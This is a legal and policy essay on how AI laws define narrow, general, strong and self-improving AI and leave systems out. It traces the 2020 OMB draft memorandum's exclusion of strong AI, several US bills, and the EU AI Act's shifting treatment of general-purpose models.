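# Exemptions for strong and self-improving AI in law, and the line between narrow and general systems

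## Narrow, general and self-improving AI, and how a legal text leaves a system out

Some laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) define which systems they cover partly by naming the ones they leave out. In January 2020 the White House's budget office issued a draft of *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) to federal agencies. The draft covers only "narrow" AI and excludes "more theoretical applications of 'strong' or 'general' AI".

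That sentence relies on a division between two kinds of AI. Lawmakers have since used much the same division in opposite ways. Some leave out the more capable kind as hypothetical, while others subject it to special duties or propose to ban it. Both approaches work only if officials, developers and courts can tell which systems the terms cover, but the terms have several meanings.

### The terms

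Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a limited set of tasks. It is also called weak, task-specific or fixed-purpose AI. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) lists game-playing, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples. It contrasts these with "General AI", a "notional future" system that would behave at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

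A year later three senators tried to write that distinction into law. The U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) defined "artificial general intelligence" as "a notional future artificial intelligence system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person" across the range of "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". It defined "narrow artificial intelligence" as a system that "addresses specific application areas", and gave the same four examples as the White House report. The bill would have created a committee of 19 voting members to advise the Secretary of Commerce on both kinds of AI, with power to revise the definitions. It went to the Senate commerce committee in December 2017 and did not advance further, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017).

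The two definitions leave a gap between them. A system that translates, writes code and answers medical questions, but falls short of a person in emotional and social behaviour, is neither general nor clearly narrow. The definition of general AI also uses the word "notional", so read literally, it would stop covering a general system once somebody built one. Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a legal commentary on the bill, called the distinction "nice but unnecessary" on the grounds that general AI was not coming any time soon.

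Congress enacted a definition of AI in 2018, in a defence authorisation act. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, treats it as Congress's first. The definition's five-part list closely follows the 2017 bill's definition of AI but leaves out the bill's distinction between narrow and general AI. The list even includes systems "designed to think or act like a human". Vought adopted this definition, so he had to distinguish narrow from strong AI separately, in the memorandum's scope section.

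General-purpose AI, which can do many distinct tasks without being built separately for each, now fills the gap that the 2017 bill left. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference from narrow AI to training. The developer of a task-specific system starts with a task and examples labelled with the right answers, such as past loan applications marked "repaid" or "defaulted". The developer of a general-purpose language model hides words in a large body of text and trains the model to fill them in. In learning to do this, the model builds an internal representation of language that it can apply to tasks it was not trained on. The EU's AI Act makes such models a legal category, defined by "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", and does not require them to match a human being.

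Strong AI is an older policy term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, and some writers add consciousness or self-improvement to the definition. Superintelligence usually means AI beyond that level. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a law paper, reserves the word for an intellect that outstrips people in almost all meaningful fields of activity. Recent bills set a lower threshold. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, requires only that a superintelligent system "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains, though it must also operate autonomously and be potentially able to modify itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set the threshold lower still. The summary of their 2026 bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system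 that matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

These definitions combine properties that a system can have separately. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else, so it had great skill and no breadth. A self-driving car is also narrow, but it has autonomy, the ability to operate with little or no human control. A language model that drafts letters and computer code on request has breadth but may have very little autonomy. Consciousness is another separate property, and we can measure what a system can do without settling whether it is conscious. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes, does not mention consciousness: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

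| Source and term | Breadth | Level of skill | Autonomy | Other properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate bill of 2017, "artificial general intelligence" | Cognitive, emotional and social behaviour | At least a person's | None required | "Notional future" system |
| Vought, "strong" or "general" AI | Wide variety of activities across domains | Human or better | None required | Consciousness; self-improvement |
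| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | Wide range of distinct tasks | Competent | None required | Others can build it into their own systems |
| OpenAI, in *Superintelligence and Law*, "artificial general intelligence" | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | High | None |
| U.S. Senate bill of 2025, "artificial superintelligence" | Most domains or tasks | Human or better | Long stretches in open-ended settings | Potential to modify itself and escape control |
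| Sanders and Casar, "artificial superintelligence" | Broad range of domains or tasks | Human or better | None required | Alternatively, ability to disempower humanity |

Vought joined the properties of strong AI with "or". Taken literally, the sentence covers a system that can do a wide variety of things at human level, even if it is not conscious and cannot improve itself. But the sentence could also be read as describing a single imagined machine with all of these properties. A capable chatbot could count as strong AI under the first reading but not the second.

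American terminology became more confusing in September 2026, when an executive order from President Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives the new term the existing statutory meaning of AI. In federal usage, the term therefore covers even a spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. California's governor responded by telling state agencies to keep the old term.

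### Three meanings of self-improvement

Vought's description of strong AI included a capacity to "self-improve", and later bills use similar language. The phrase can refer to three different things.

The most ordinary kind of self-improvement is learning after release. An online service might use a program that spots fraudulent log-ins and keeps adjusting to new log-ins while in use. The program improves, but only at spotting fraud. The 2018 statute counts as AI any system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets", which is broad enough to cover learning before or after release. A law that excluded or banned everything that improves with experience would also exclude or ban much everyday machine learning.

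Self-modification, by contrast, means that a system changes its own code or its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The 2025 U.S. Senate bill refers to AI that could "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that might plausibly get around human control. The wording about control matters because it distinguishes such AI from systems that only repair themselves. The National Science and Technology Council mentions systems that find and fix security flaws in their own operation, and such a repair changes code without raising general ability or weakening oversight.

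*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a loop in which AI helps with its own research and development, which yields better AI, which helps further. The gains can come from better code and chip designs, from better data, or from many AI agents dividing up the work. The "self" refers only to the structure of the loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the same point about the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "ultraintelligent machine" that helps to design better machines. The loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres without any program rewriting itself, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The paper also distinguishes AI assistance with research from an autonomous process, in which AI systems generate, test and carry out most of the improvements under limited human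 direction, and evidence of the first is not enough to show the second.

The difference between self-modification and AI-run research matters when drafting a law. A company's model could design the experiments, write the training code and select the data for the next model while its own weights stay frozen. A rule about systems that modify themselves would not cover this company, because none of its systems has modified itself. The improvement happens across successive models, so a rule aimed at it has to apply to an activity or a developer. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have allowed for this. Separately from their definition of superintelligence, they list "automated AI development capabilities" among the things that government testing should track. Vought's wording, about a system that improves "its general cognitive abilities", fits self-modification well but may not cover AI-run research.

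### Five ways to leave a system out

A drafter can leave a system out of a legal text through the definition of AI, an express exclusion, a threshold, an exemption for an activity, or silence. Some of these methods are much easier to notice than others.

A law's definition of AI is the first test of which systems it covers. The US statutory definition that the 2026 executive order borrows covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Read strictly, it would exclude systems that pursued goals no person had given them, which are the systems that worry many people most. A court might well answer that somebody started the system with some objective in mind. Still, coverage can depend on a few words, and Cavello and colleagues cite the addition of "implicit objectives" as one example of how small changes alter a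 law's reach.

An express exclusion takes out a system that the definition would otherwise include. In the 2020 memorandum, for example, Vought excluded both strong AI and the government's own use of AI. Such an exclusion is at least visible, and it removes the system only from the text that contains it. A memorandum to agencies could not override any statute that already applied to strong AI.

A legal text with a threshold covers only systems above a certain number. The main duties in the 2025 U.S. Senate bill apply only when a developer uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. They don't cover a model trained with half as many operations, however capable it turns out to be.

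An exemption relieves a person or an activity, such as research, of duties even though the text covers the system itself. Vought encouraged agencies to grant waivers and to allow pilot programmes with "safe harbors" for specific AI applications, so that firms could experiment under lighter rules. The definition of an activity can have a similar effect less openly. The 2025 Senate bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying without compliance therefore does not cover a developer's internal use of a model, although the developer must still take part in the government's testing programme.

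A legal text can also leave a system out by silence, which is the hardest way to spot because no sentence states the exclusion. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems into risk levels largely by their purpose. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) explains that a system without a fixed purpose does not fit this scheme, since its users can apply it to many purposes with different levels of risk. The draft left such systems out because it was built around a feature they lack, not because the drafters had decided to exempt them.

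### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and vagueness

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers systems that do not pose the problem the law is meant to address. In 2022, for example, the EU's governments proposed to define general-purpose AI as systems intended for "generally applicable functions" such as image recognition or pattern detection. Uuk and colleagues warned that this might include linear regression, a basic statistical method that fits a straight line to data. The 2018 US definition is broader still, and according to Cavello and colleagues it could cover nearly any intelligent system. Whether that breadth is a problem depends on how the definition is used. The Department of Defense needed a common vocabulary for planning and budgets, and a broad definition does little harm there. If a licence requirement used the same definition, thousands of harmless programs would need a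 licence.

The opposite error is under-inclusion, where the law misses systems that do pose the problem. Definitions that require several properties at once are prone to it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, a system that outperformed people at nearly everything but had no potential to alter its own functions would not count as superintelligent. Numerical thresholds add another difficulty, because developers can aim to stay just below them. Uuk and colleagues caution about this for any rule that counts the tasks a system can do.

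A bill can also define one kind of AI system but impose duties that suit another. Wang and colleagues found this mismatch in two state bills. New York's A6453-B defines AI by its predictions, recommendations and decisions, yet its provisions against the theft of model weights are clearly aimed at systems that generate text or images. Although the definition in New Mexico's HB 60 includes systems that generate content, the bill requires developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit-scoring program but very little sense for a chatbot.

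Vagueness is a separate fault from breadth. A threshold of 10^26 operations may be too high or too low, but it is precise, while "significant generality" has no clear cutoff. Uuk and colleagues cite a survey of EU start-ups about the 2022 draft definition, in which 13% could not tell whether their products were general-purpose AI and another 45% said they were, though the draft gave no clear criteria. Congress used to be able to leave such questions to agencies. Cavello and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision significantly weakened agencies' authority to interpret statutes, so more now depends on the wording Congress enacts.

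Vagueness matters most where the penalty is criminal. A company that is unsure whether a reporting duty applies can ask the regulator, or file the report anyway and lose some time. An engineer who faces prison has no easy way to be safe except to abandon work that may be lawful. A vague definition also lets prosecutors choose whom to charge. For these reasons, US courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids.

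The two superintelligence bills handle this risk differently. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the definition of superintelligence guides what the Department of Energy looks for and carries no penalty. The fines, at least $1 million for each day of violation, apply to developers of systems above an exact number of operations. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems that meet its capability definition, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It is unclear whether a system matches "human" performance when it equals an average person or only when it equals a specialist, and how many domains make a broad range. The definition also covers a system that people could "easily" modify to reach that level, so a developer would need to know the answers before training began. The sponsors also propose a new federal agency, whose rules could answer some of these questions before anyone was charged.

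## The case for leaving hypothetical AI out of today's rules

Vought's exclusion of strong AI never took effect, because it appeared only in the draft of his memorandum. In February 2019 President Trump had ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to advise federal agencies on regulating AI. The draft came out in early January 2020, and OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) gave the public until 13 March to respond. OMB issued the final version, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020 without the sentence on strong AI.

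### How the exclusion disappeared

In the draft memorandum, Vought adopted Congress's 2018 definition of AI, stated that the memorandum "focuses on" narrow AI, and excluded strong or general AI (conscious, human-level across many domains, or self-improving) from its scope.

In the final memorandum, Vought kept the first two steps almost word for word and dropped the third. The final text, including its appendices, does not mention strong AI, general AI, sentience, consciousness or self-improvement. Where the exclusion had been, it has a sentence addressing the memorandum to all agencies, "including independent regulatory agencies".

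That new sentence probably came from the public comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), a business lobby, had objected that the draft did not apply to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. Several other edits match requests from business groups, including Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and CCIA (2020), a trade association for computer and communications companies.

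| Subject | January draft | November final | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or general AI | Excluded | Not mentioned | No known commenter |
| Independent regulators | Not named | Named | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Form of new rules | Flexible and performance-based | Also "technology neutral" | U.S. Chamber of Commerce; CCIA |
| Reason for a new rule | Explain the need for it | Also "articulate a clear public policy need" | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
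| Resilience of AI systems | Consider methods for "guaranteeing" it | Consider methods for "providing" it | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Information Quality Act | Not cited | Cited | Business Roundtable |

The comments offer no such explanation for the missing exclusion. On scope, the Chamber discussed which agencies the memorandum should reach, and Business Roundtable did not discuss strong AI. EPIC (2020), a privacy organisation, challenged a different exclusion and asked OMB to cover the government's own use of AI. In *Comments filed with Executive Office of the President* (Levey, 2020), the Committee for Justice addressed only fairness and transparency. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) concentrated on cost-benefit analysis and the draft's ten principles. No commenter seems to have argued for or against excluding strong AI.

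OMB gave no reason either. When it finished a later AI memorandum, it explained its response to the comments in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), but there appears to be no equivalent paper for the 2020 memorandum. The drafters may have thought the exclusion was redundant, since the sentence before it already announced a focus on narrow AI. Or they may have thought a memorandum recommending technology-neutral rules should not exclude a technology by name. The first explanation fits the text better, because a drafter worried about neutrality would probably have removed the focus on narrow AI as well.

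### What the exclusion would have done in law

A memorandum of this kind instructs officials who are deciding whether to write a rule, and it creates no duties for companies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes OMB's AI memoranda as a link between the principles in executive orders and agencies' daily practice.

Vought's instructions mostly discouraged new rules. Agencies "must avoid" actions that needlessly hamper AI innovation. They should assess a rule's effect on innovation, and consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary. Two days after the draft's release, Feldman (2020), a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, cited its warning against a "precautionary approach" in a letter to the commission's acting chairman.

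Excluding a system from a safety law frees it from duties, but excluding it from Vought's draft would have removed a presumption against imposing them. If OMB had issued the draft unchanged and the Department of Transportation had then wanted a rule for a machine that could run any vehicle, port or warehouse as well as a person could, the memorandum's warnings about innovation would not have applied to that rule. The department would still have needed authority from Congress. It would also have had to weigh costs and benefits, as a 1993 executive order requires for significant rules on any subject.

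The exclusion would also have removed one reason for agencies to think about strong AI. Vought required agencies to send OMB a plan listing their legal powers over AI, the important uses of AI in their field and any rules they were considering. The memorandum's principle on safety and security would not have applied to strong AI, and an agency could have left it out of the plan. This loss probably mattered more than the freedom to regulate, since no agency is known to have been planning a rule on strong AI in 2020.

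OMB may therefore have made general systems harder to regulate by deleting the exclusion. The phrase "focuses on" does not exclude anything, so a general system that met the statutory definition would arguably fall under the final memorandum. Its developer could then quote the warnings against precaution to any agency that proposed a rule. The agency could reply that the whole memorandum concerns narrow AI, because that is its stated focus. The text supports either reading, and courts rarely get to settle such questions because guidance of this kind usually gives outsiders no right to sue.

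The definition that Vought adopted adds to the difficulty. Its category of human-like systems expressly includes neural networks and, on its face, covers strong AI. In the draft, the specific sentence excluding strong AI would have prevailed over the general definition. The definition depends on a designer's aim or technique, so it covers even a neural network that sorts holiday photographs. The exclusion depended on what a system could do, and would have removed a neural network only if it gained one of the properties of strong AI. The final text has no such exclusion, so a network that gained one would still be covered.

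Vought's memorandum covers the risks that people usually associate with strong AI. In an appendix to both versions, Vought warns that an AI application's pursuit of its goals may "diverge from the underlying or original human intent", and advises agencies to consider "capability control methods" for higher-risk applications, a phrase familiar from writing on superintelligence. Under the draft, an agency could have studied diverging goals in a trading program or a delivery drone, but the draft excluded the systems in which divergence could do the most damage.

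### Similar lines in other policy texts

Vought's division had precedents. The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report for the Obama White House accepted the view of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy, because the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not those worries were justified. It said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund research on the longer-term ones. It also recommended that officials monitor progress in AI, especially milestones, and report to senior leaders. Vought's draft had no provision for such monitoring.

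Germany's 2018 national AI strategy distinguishes strong AI, which would match or exceed human intellectual abilities, from weak AI, which solves specific problems. The government based its plans on weak AI. The strategy treats self-optimisation as a normal feature of weak AI, whereas Vought listed self-improvement as a characteristic of strong AI. The two positions are compatible only because Vought specified improvement in "general cognitive abilities". Without those words, he would have excluded much of what Germany planned to fund. A 2019 discussion paper on AI ethics, which Australia's national science agency prepared for the government, also focused on narrow AI.

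The consequences of leaving strong AI out depended on the kind of document. The German strategy guided research and investment, and the Australian paper sought views on ethical principles, so the choice affected what officials funded or discussed. In Vought's draft, it determined which systems the instructions to regulators covered. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did not mention general-purpose systems, and this omission had greater consequences because the draft was a proposed law with duties for companies.

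Neither Vought nor the commenters gave a full defence of the exclusion, but the memorandum, the comments and the 2016 report together contain the parts of a good one.

### No evidence to weigh

Vought asked agencies for an analysis that nobody could do for strong AI in 2020. According to the appendix, an agency should first identify the problem and explain why it calls for federal action, then estimate the benefits and costs of each possible rule, both in money and in physical units such as accidents avoided. It should also compare the AI application with whatever it replaces. For a program that helps drivers brake, the agency can compare crash records for cars with and without it. Strong AI had no accident record, price or users, so any figures would have been guesses.

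Several commenters thought that rules based on guesses would do harm. Google (2020) urged agencies not to judge AI solely by its immediate impacts or "hypothetical downsides", and to run pilot programmes instead of relying on speculative forecasts. American Action Forum's *Comments regarding “Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications”* (2020) mentioned Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's fears of catastrophe, and warned that policies based on fear slow useful applications along with dangerous ones. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) argues that when a technology's uses are still uncertain, rules specific to that technology may produce "targeting errors", prohibiting beneficial uses while missing the actual harms.

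The main objection is that a lack of evidence about a machine that does not exist is very weak evidence of how dangerous it would be. Vought's own test for an unacceptable risk includes harm with "expected costs greater than expected benefits". An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 billion. The American Action Forum accepted that regulators may need to act against catastrophic and irreversible harms, but only where these are "highly probable". That condition excludes the unlikely disasters that an expected-cost test would count.

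A defender of the exclusion can answer that nobody knew whether the probability was one in a thousand or one in a billion, and that people can justify any rule with an invented number. That is a good reason not to have written detailed rules for strong AI in 2020, but a weaker reason to put the subject out of scope. Vought told agencies to describe in words whatever they could not quantify, and suggested public requests for information as a way to communicate about risk. The exclusion would have left strong AI out of that work too.

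This argument weakened once general-purpose systems came into wide use. Agencies can test these systems, collect reports of failures and compare the results with those of people doing the same work. The argument holds for systems well beyond any that exist, because regulators still have to extrapolate to those.

### Agencies divided by sector

Congress has mostly given regulators power over industries and products, such as medical devices for the Food and Drug Administration and vehicles for the Department of Transportation. Narrow AI fits this arrangement. A program that reads X-rays, for example, belongs with medical devices. Business Roundtable argued that it would be unwise to apply exactly the same standards to self-driving cars, virtual assistants and fraud detection. American Action Forum quoted an earlier prediction by its analyst Will Rinehart that AI would make regulation differ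 more from industry to industry. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* criticized the final memorandum in other respects but approved of rules specific to a sector and a type of application. On this view, strong AI could not be assigned to any agency under the memorandum, because each was told to work within its own field.

Strong AI had no natural regulator, so every agency could assume it was somebody else's job. That was a reason for OMB, which coordinates the agencies, to take an interest. The memorandum already contained a principle on coordination between agencies, and Vought could have asked them to report jointly on systems that crossed their boundaries.

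General-purpose systems have made the problem common. The virtual assistant in Business Roundtable's example may now answer questions about medicines, contracts and investments. A fault in its underlying model can affect all of these fields at once, while each regulator sees only the cases in its own. Sector rules still make sense for what a hospital or a bank does with AI, but they no longer justify leaving general systems out of today's rules, because those systems are now widely used in the sectors themselves.

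### Definitions that nobody can test

Google warned regulators that definitions are difficult because they must be flexible enough for a changing technology without being "so vague and overbroad" that they create needless uncertainty. Strong AI was especially hard to define. Vought described it as AI that "may exhibit sentience or consciousness", for which no accepted test exists, and that has capacities "similar to or beyond" those of humans, but did not specify which humans or how to measure those capacities. A regulator who based duties on those words would have invited disputes about whom they bound.

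The same words cause trouble in an exclusion, because officials who cannot tell which systems are strong AI cannot tell which systems the memorandum leaves out. A company could call its product narrow to gain the memorandum's protection, and an agency that wanted more discretion could call the same product general. The argument therefore counts against any text that relies on the term, including Vought's draft. A drafter who took it seriously would leave strong AI unmentioned, as OMB eventually did, or would base the rules on something officials can check.

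The wide use of general-purpose systems has only partly changed this argument. Researchers can now measure how many tasks a system performs and how well, whereas in 2020 such systems were still hypothetical. Consciousness is as hard to test for as it was then. A drafter today could leave consciousness out and define general AI by measured performance, but that definition might not be precise enough to apply.

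### Present harms first

Officials have limited time, and AI was already harming people in 2020. Brookings lists several tasks they faced. The Food and Drug Administration had to decide how to keep AI-based medical devices safe while letting manufacturers update them with new data. Labour and civil-rights officials had to examine how algorithms affected hiring, pay and workplace safety, and the health department had to prevent discrimination in the services that algorithms allocate. EPIC wanted prohibitions on secret profiling and on "unitary scoring" of individuals. For people with these concerns, work on conscious machines took time away from helping those already harmed by AI, such as job applicants rejected by faulty software.

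Brookings wanted more regulation and American Action Forum wanted less, but both wanted agencies to concentrate on harms they could identify. The National Science and Technology Council added that work on present risks is also good preparation for later ones. An agency that learns to test a medical program for safety and security gains staff and methods it can use on a more general system.

The exclusion did little to serve this goal, however. Leaving strong AI out of a memorandum does not by itself direct attention to present harms such as discrimination in hiring, and Brookings complained that OMB had neglected present harms too. The final memorandum states that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues", and Brookings feared that its principles would become a checklist that agencies had to complete before writing any rule.

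American Action Forum's *AI Regulation and the Administration* (2020), a newsletter published two weeks after the draft, approved of the administration's light touch but argued that general AI was the subject most in need of attention. It argued that narrow AI does not seem to raise new regulatory issues, because society would already regulate any objective it wanted to limit, and "how it gets done doesn't matter so much". It called the question of how to regulate general AI "an important policy issue". If that analysis is right, Vought's draft gave agencies guidance on the kind of AI that needed it least.

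The argument for putting present harms first has weakened more than any other reason for the exclusion. It depended on a contrast between harms that narrow systems were already causing and harms that general systems might cause one day. Once millions of people were using general-purpose systems, those systems were causing some of the present harms, so officials who put present harms first had to deal with general AI too.

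### Freedom to legislate later

The last reason is the "pacing problem" described in American Action Forum's comments, in which technology moves faster than the policies that govern it. The group proposes soft law, meaning guidance, pilot programmes and voluntary standards that officials can revise quickly. A premature statute on strong AI might have locked in the assumptions of 2020 for decades, whereas a later OMB director could replace a memorandum without a vote in Congress. If strong AI turned out to be close, lawmakers could act then, knowing much more about it.

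Waiting has real value when useful information arrives before any irreversible harm and somebody acts on it. Two commentators on the memorandum gave reasons to doubt that anybody would act. Business Roundtable, which supported the draft, observed that agencies "very rarely" review their existing rules. Brookings found it hard to imagine that the incoming Biden administration would prioritize changing the guidance.

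Wide use of general systems has both strengthened and weakened the argument for waiting. Lawmakers who waited know more about these systems than they could have known in 2020, so they can write better rules. But businesses and the public already depend on these products, which makes strict rules more expensive and gives many people an interest in opposing them.

A memorandum to agencies cannot bind Congress, so lawmakers were free to legislate on strong AI later with or without the draft's exclusion. The final text excluded no kind of AI by name.

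## The case for a separate legal category for general-purpose AI

The European Union wrote an exclusion for general-purpose systems into a draft of its AI Act, removed it six months later, and in 2024 enacted special duties for the models behind those systems. The exclusion never took effect, so nobody can measure its results. But governments, businesses and researchers recorded what they thought of each version, so the Act is a much better test of exclusion than Vought's memorandum.

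Most of the dispute was about which company should do the compliance work. Suppose a firm with ten employees sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm pays a much larger company for access to a language model, adds its own instructions and a screen for recruiters, and sells the result under its own name. If the tool marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, the cause may be the model's training data, the firm's instructions, or both.

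### A law built on intended purpose

EU product-safety law starts from what a manufacturer says a product is for. The manufacturer assesses the risks of that use, documents the assessment and is responsible for the result. The Commission applied the same method to AI in its April 2021 proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (European Commission, 2021). It prohibited some practices and set requirements for "high-risk" systems. For most software, the risk level depended on the intended purpose, and hiring was listed as high-risk.

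The requirements also depended on a system having an intended purpose. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, had to identify risks in view of that purpose, test the system against it, and use relevant and representative training data. The hiring firm can do most of this, for instance by giving the tool pairs of CVs that are identical except for the names and comparing the rankings. The model company has no equivalent test, because its model also writes poems, summarises contracts and corrects computer code. Its training data would also have to be representative for all these uses, and data that represent job applicants well do not represent contracts.

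So even if a general-purpose system had fit on the list of high-risk uses, its provider could not have carried out the required checks. *A law for foundation models*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI policy site, compares the models behind such systems to "mouldable digital plasticine" and calls a fixed list of uses "too static" for models that learn new tasks and combine different fields.

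Under the Commission's proposal, the hiring firm would have had every duty for the tool. The model company would probably have had none, although the proposal did not address the point. A regulator might have argued that a company that mentioned recruitment in its advertising had given its model that purpose.

### Slovenia's exclusion

In November 2021, Slovenia proposed a new Article 52a for general-purpose AI while it chaired the Council of the EU, where the national governments negotiate. One reason, according to its *Progress report* (Council of the European Union, 2021), was that when somebody builds a general-purpose system into another product, the original provider may have little or no influence over whether that product complies with the law.

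The article's first paragraph turned the gap in the Commission's proposal into a rule by stating that selling or using a general-purpose system did not in itself bring the system under the law. An accompanying recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, explained that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

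The other paragraphs assigned the duties to whoever supplied a purpose. A company that built a general-purpose system into a high-risk product became the provider, "with or without modifying it". The hiring firm would have carried all the duties, as under the Commission's proposal, but the model company would have been certain that it had none. If the model company had launched its own hiring tool, it would have been that tool's provider. Article 52a also applied to anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a covered purpose. Read literally, this would have made a shop owner who pasted ten CVs into a chatbot and asked for a ranking a provider, with the same paperwork as a software company.

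There was a reasonable case for this, because a company cannot assess uses it does not know about, and it is fair to hold a firm responsible for choosing to enter the hiring business. In *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, Malgieri and Tiani (2021) expected more clarity and lighter burdens for developers, but warned of a "slippery slope towards protection gaps and fewer design duties". The loss of design duties matters most in the hiring example, because the small firm can change the model's instructions but cannot retrain it.

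According to the progress report, several governments had already noted that providers would carry most of the obligations, even though the boundaries between companies in an AI supply chain are often unclear. They suggested reconsidering who should be responsible for what.

### The reversal of 2022

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022. In May it deleted Article 52a and proposed Articles 4a to 4c in its place. Its note, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Council of the European Union, 2022), described the aim as dividing responsibility more fairly between the providers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build on them.

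Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Because such a system has no intended purpose, France wanted the provider to read any reference to that purpose in the requirements as a reference to possible high-risk uses. The model company would have had to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and meet accuracy and security standards. France left out the requirement for human oversight, presumably because only the employer can decide who reviews a ranking.

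In the example, the hiring firm would have kept its duties for the tool, but the model company would also have had duties, including giving the firm the information it needed to comply. The substitution would have burdened the model company with considering all of a language model's possible uses in hiring, lending, education, policing and border control.

Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if its instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses, as long as it acted in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If the model company had used this exemption, the hiring firm would have lost its right to information and would also have been selling a use that its supplier prohibited. France also exempted small and medium-sized companies from Article 4b, so a hiring firm that bought its model from a start-up would have had no right to information either.

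*General approach* (Council of the European Union, 2022), the governments' common position, kept this structure but postponed its main effect. The model company would have had to meet the high-risk requirements only after the Commission had specified how to adapt them to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have had up to 18 months from the law's entry into force, and would first have had to consult and assess the impact. The governments also closed a loophole in the French text, which exempted a provider that excluded "any" high-risk uses. Because that might have meant just one, the final wording required the provider to exclude "all" of them.

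The governments' ambassadors approved this text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, on 30 November. France had already put general-purpose systems back into the law six months before the launch, because of the argument about supply chains. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe EU legislators as surprised by the popularity of such systems in 2023, and ChatGPT may explain the urgency of the later negotiations.

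### Industry's case against inclusion

Business associations preferred the Commission's original approach. BusinessEurope, which speaks for national employers' federations, objected in late 2022 that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It predicted that the rules would cut Europe off from systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas, and asked for an impact assessment. A week after the ministers' vote, Bitkom's *Comment on the Council’s General Approach* (2022) made the same objection on behalf of more than 2,000 German digital companies. Bitkom also objected to leaving the Commission to decide the central question of what a model company must do.

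Bitkom offered amendments in case it lost the main argument. One would have assigned each requirement to the party "best suited to control the risks", if necessary by contract. Another would have let a supplier permit a particular high-risk use if the customer agreed in writing to take over the supplier's obligations, though the supplier would still have had to provide the essential information.

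Despite its opening objection, Bitkom accepts in these amendments that the model company can best control some risks. It disputes only whether a statute or a contract should divide the work. A bank that buys a model can negotiate such a contract, but a ten-person firm will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, and the supplier has an incentive to use them to pass its duties on to the customer.

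### Parliament regulates the model

In 2023 the European Parliament put duties on the models underlying general-purpose systems, instead of asking which high-risk uses those systems might have. An April draft, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), called these "foundational models" and said they could do many tasks, "including some for which they were not specifically developed and trained". Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act*.

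*The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, an analysis by the law firm Fieldfisher, explains that the duties Parliament proposed would have applied before a company released a model, whether it sold the model alone or inside a product. The hiring firm would still have been responsible for its tool, but the model company would have had to test and document its model even if nobody had yet thought of using it for hiring. A company can carry out these duties without knowing the model's final use.

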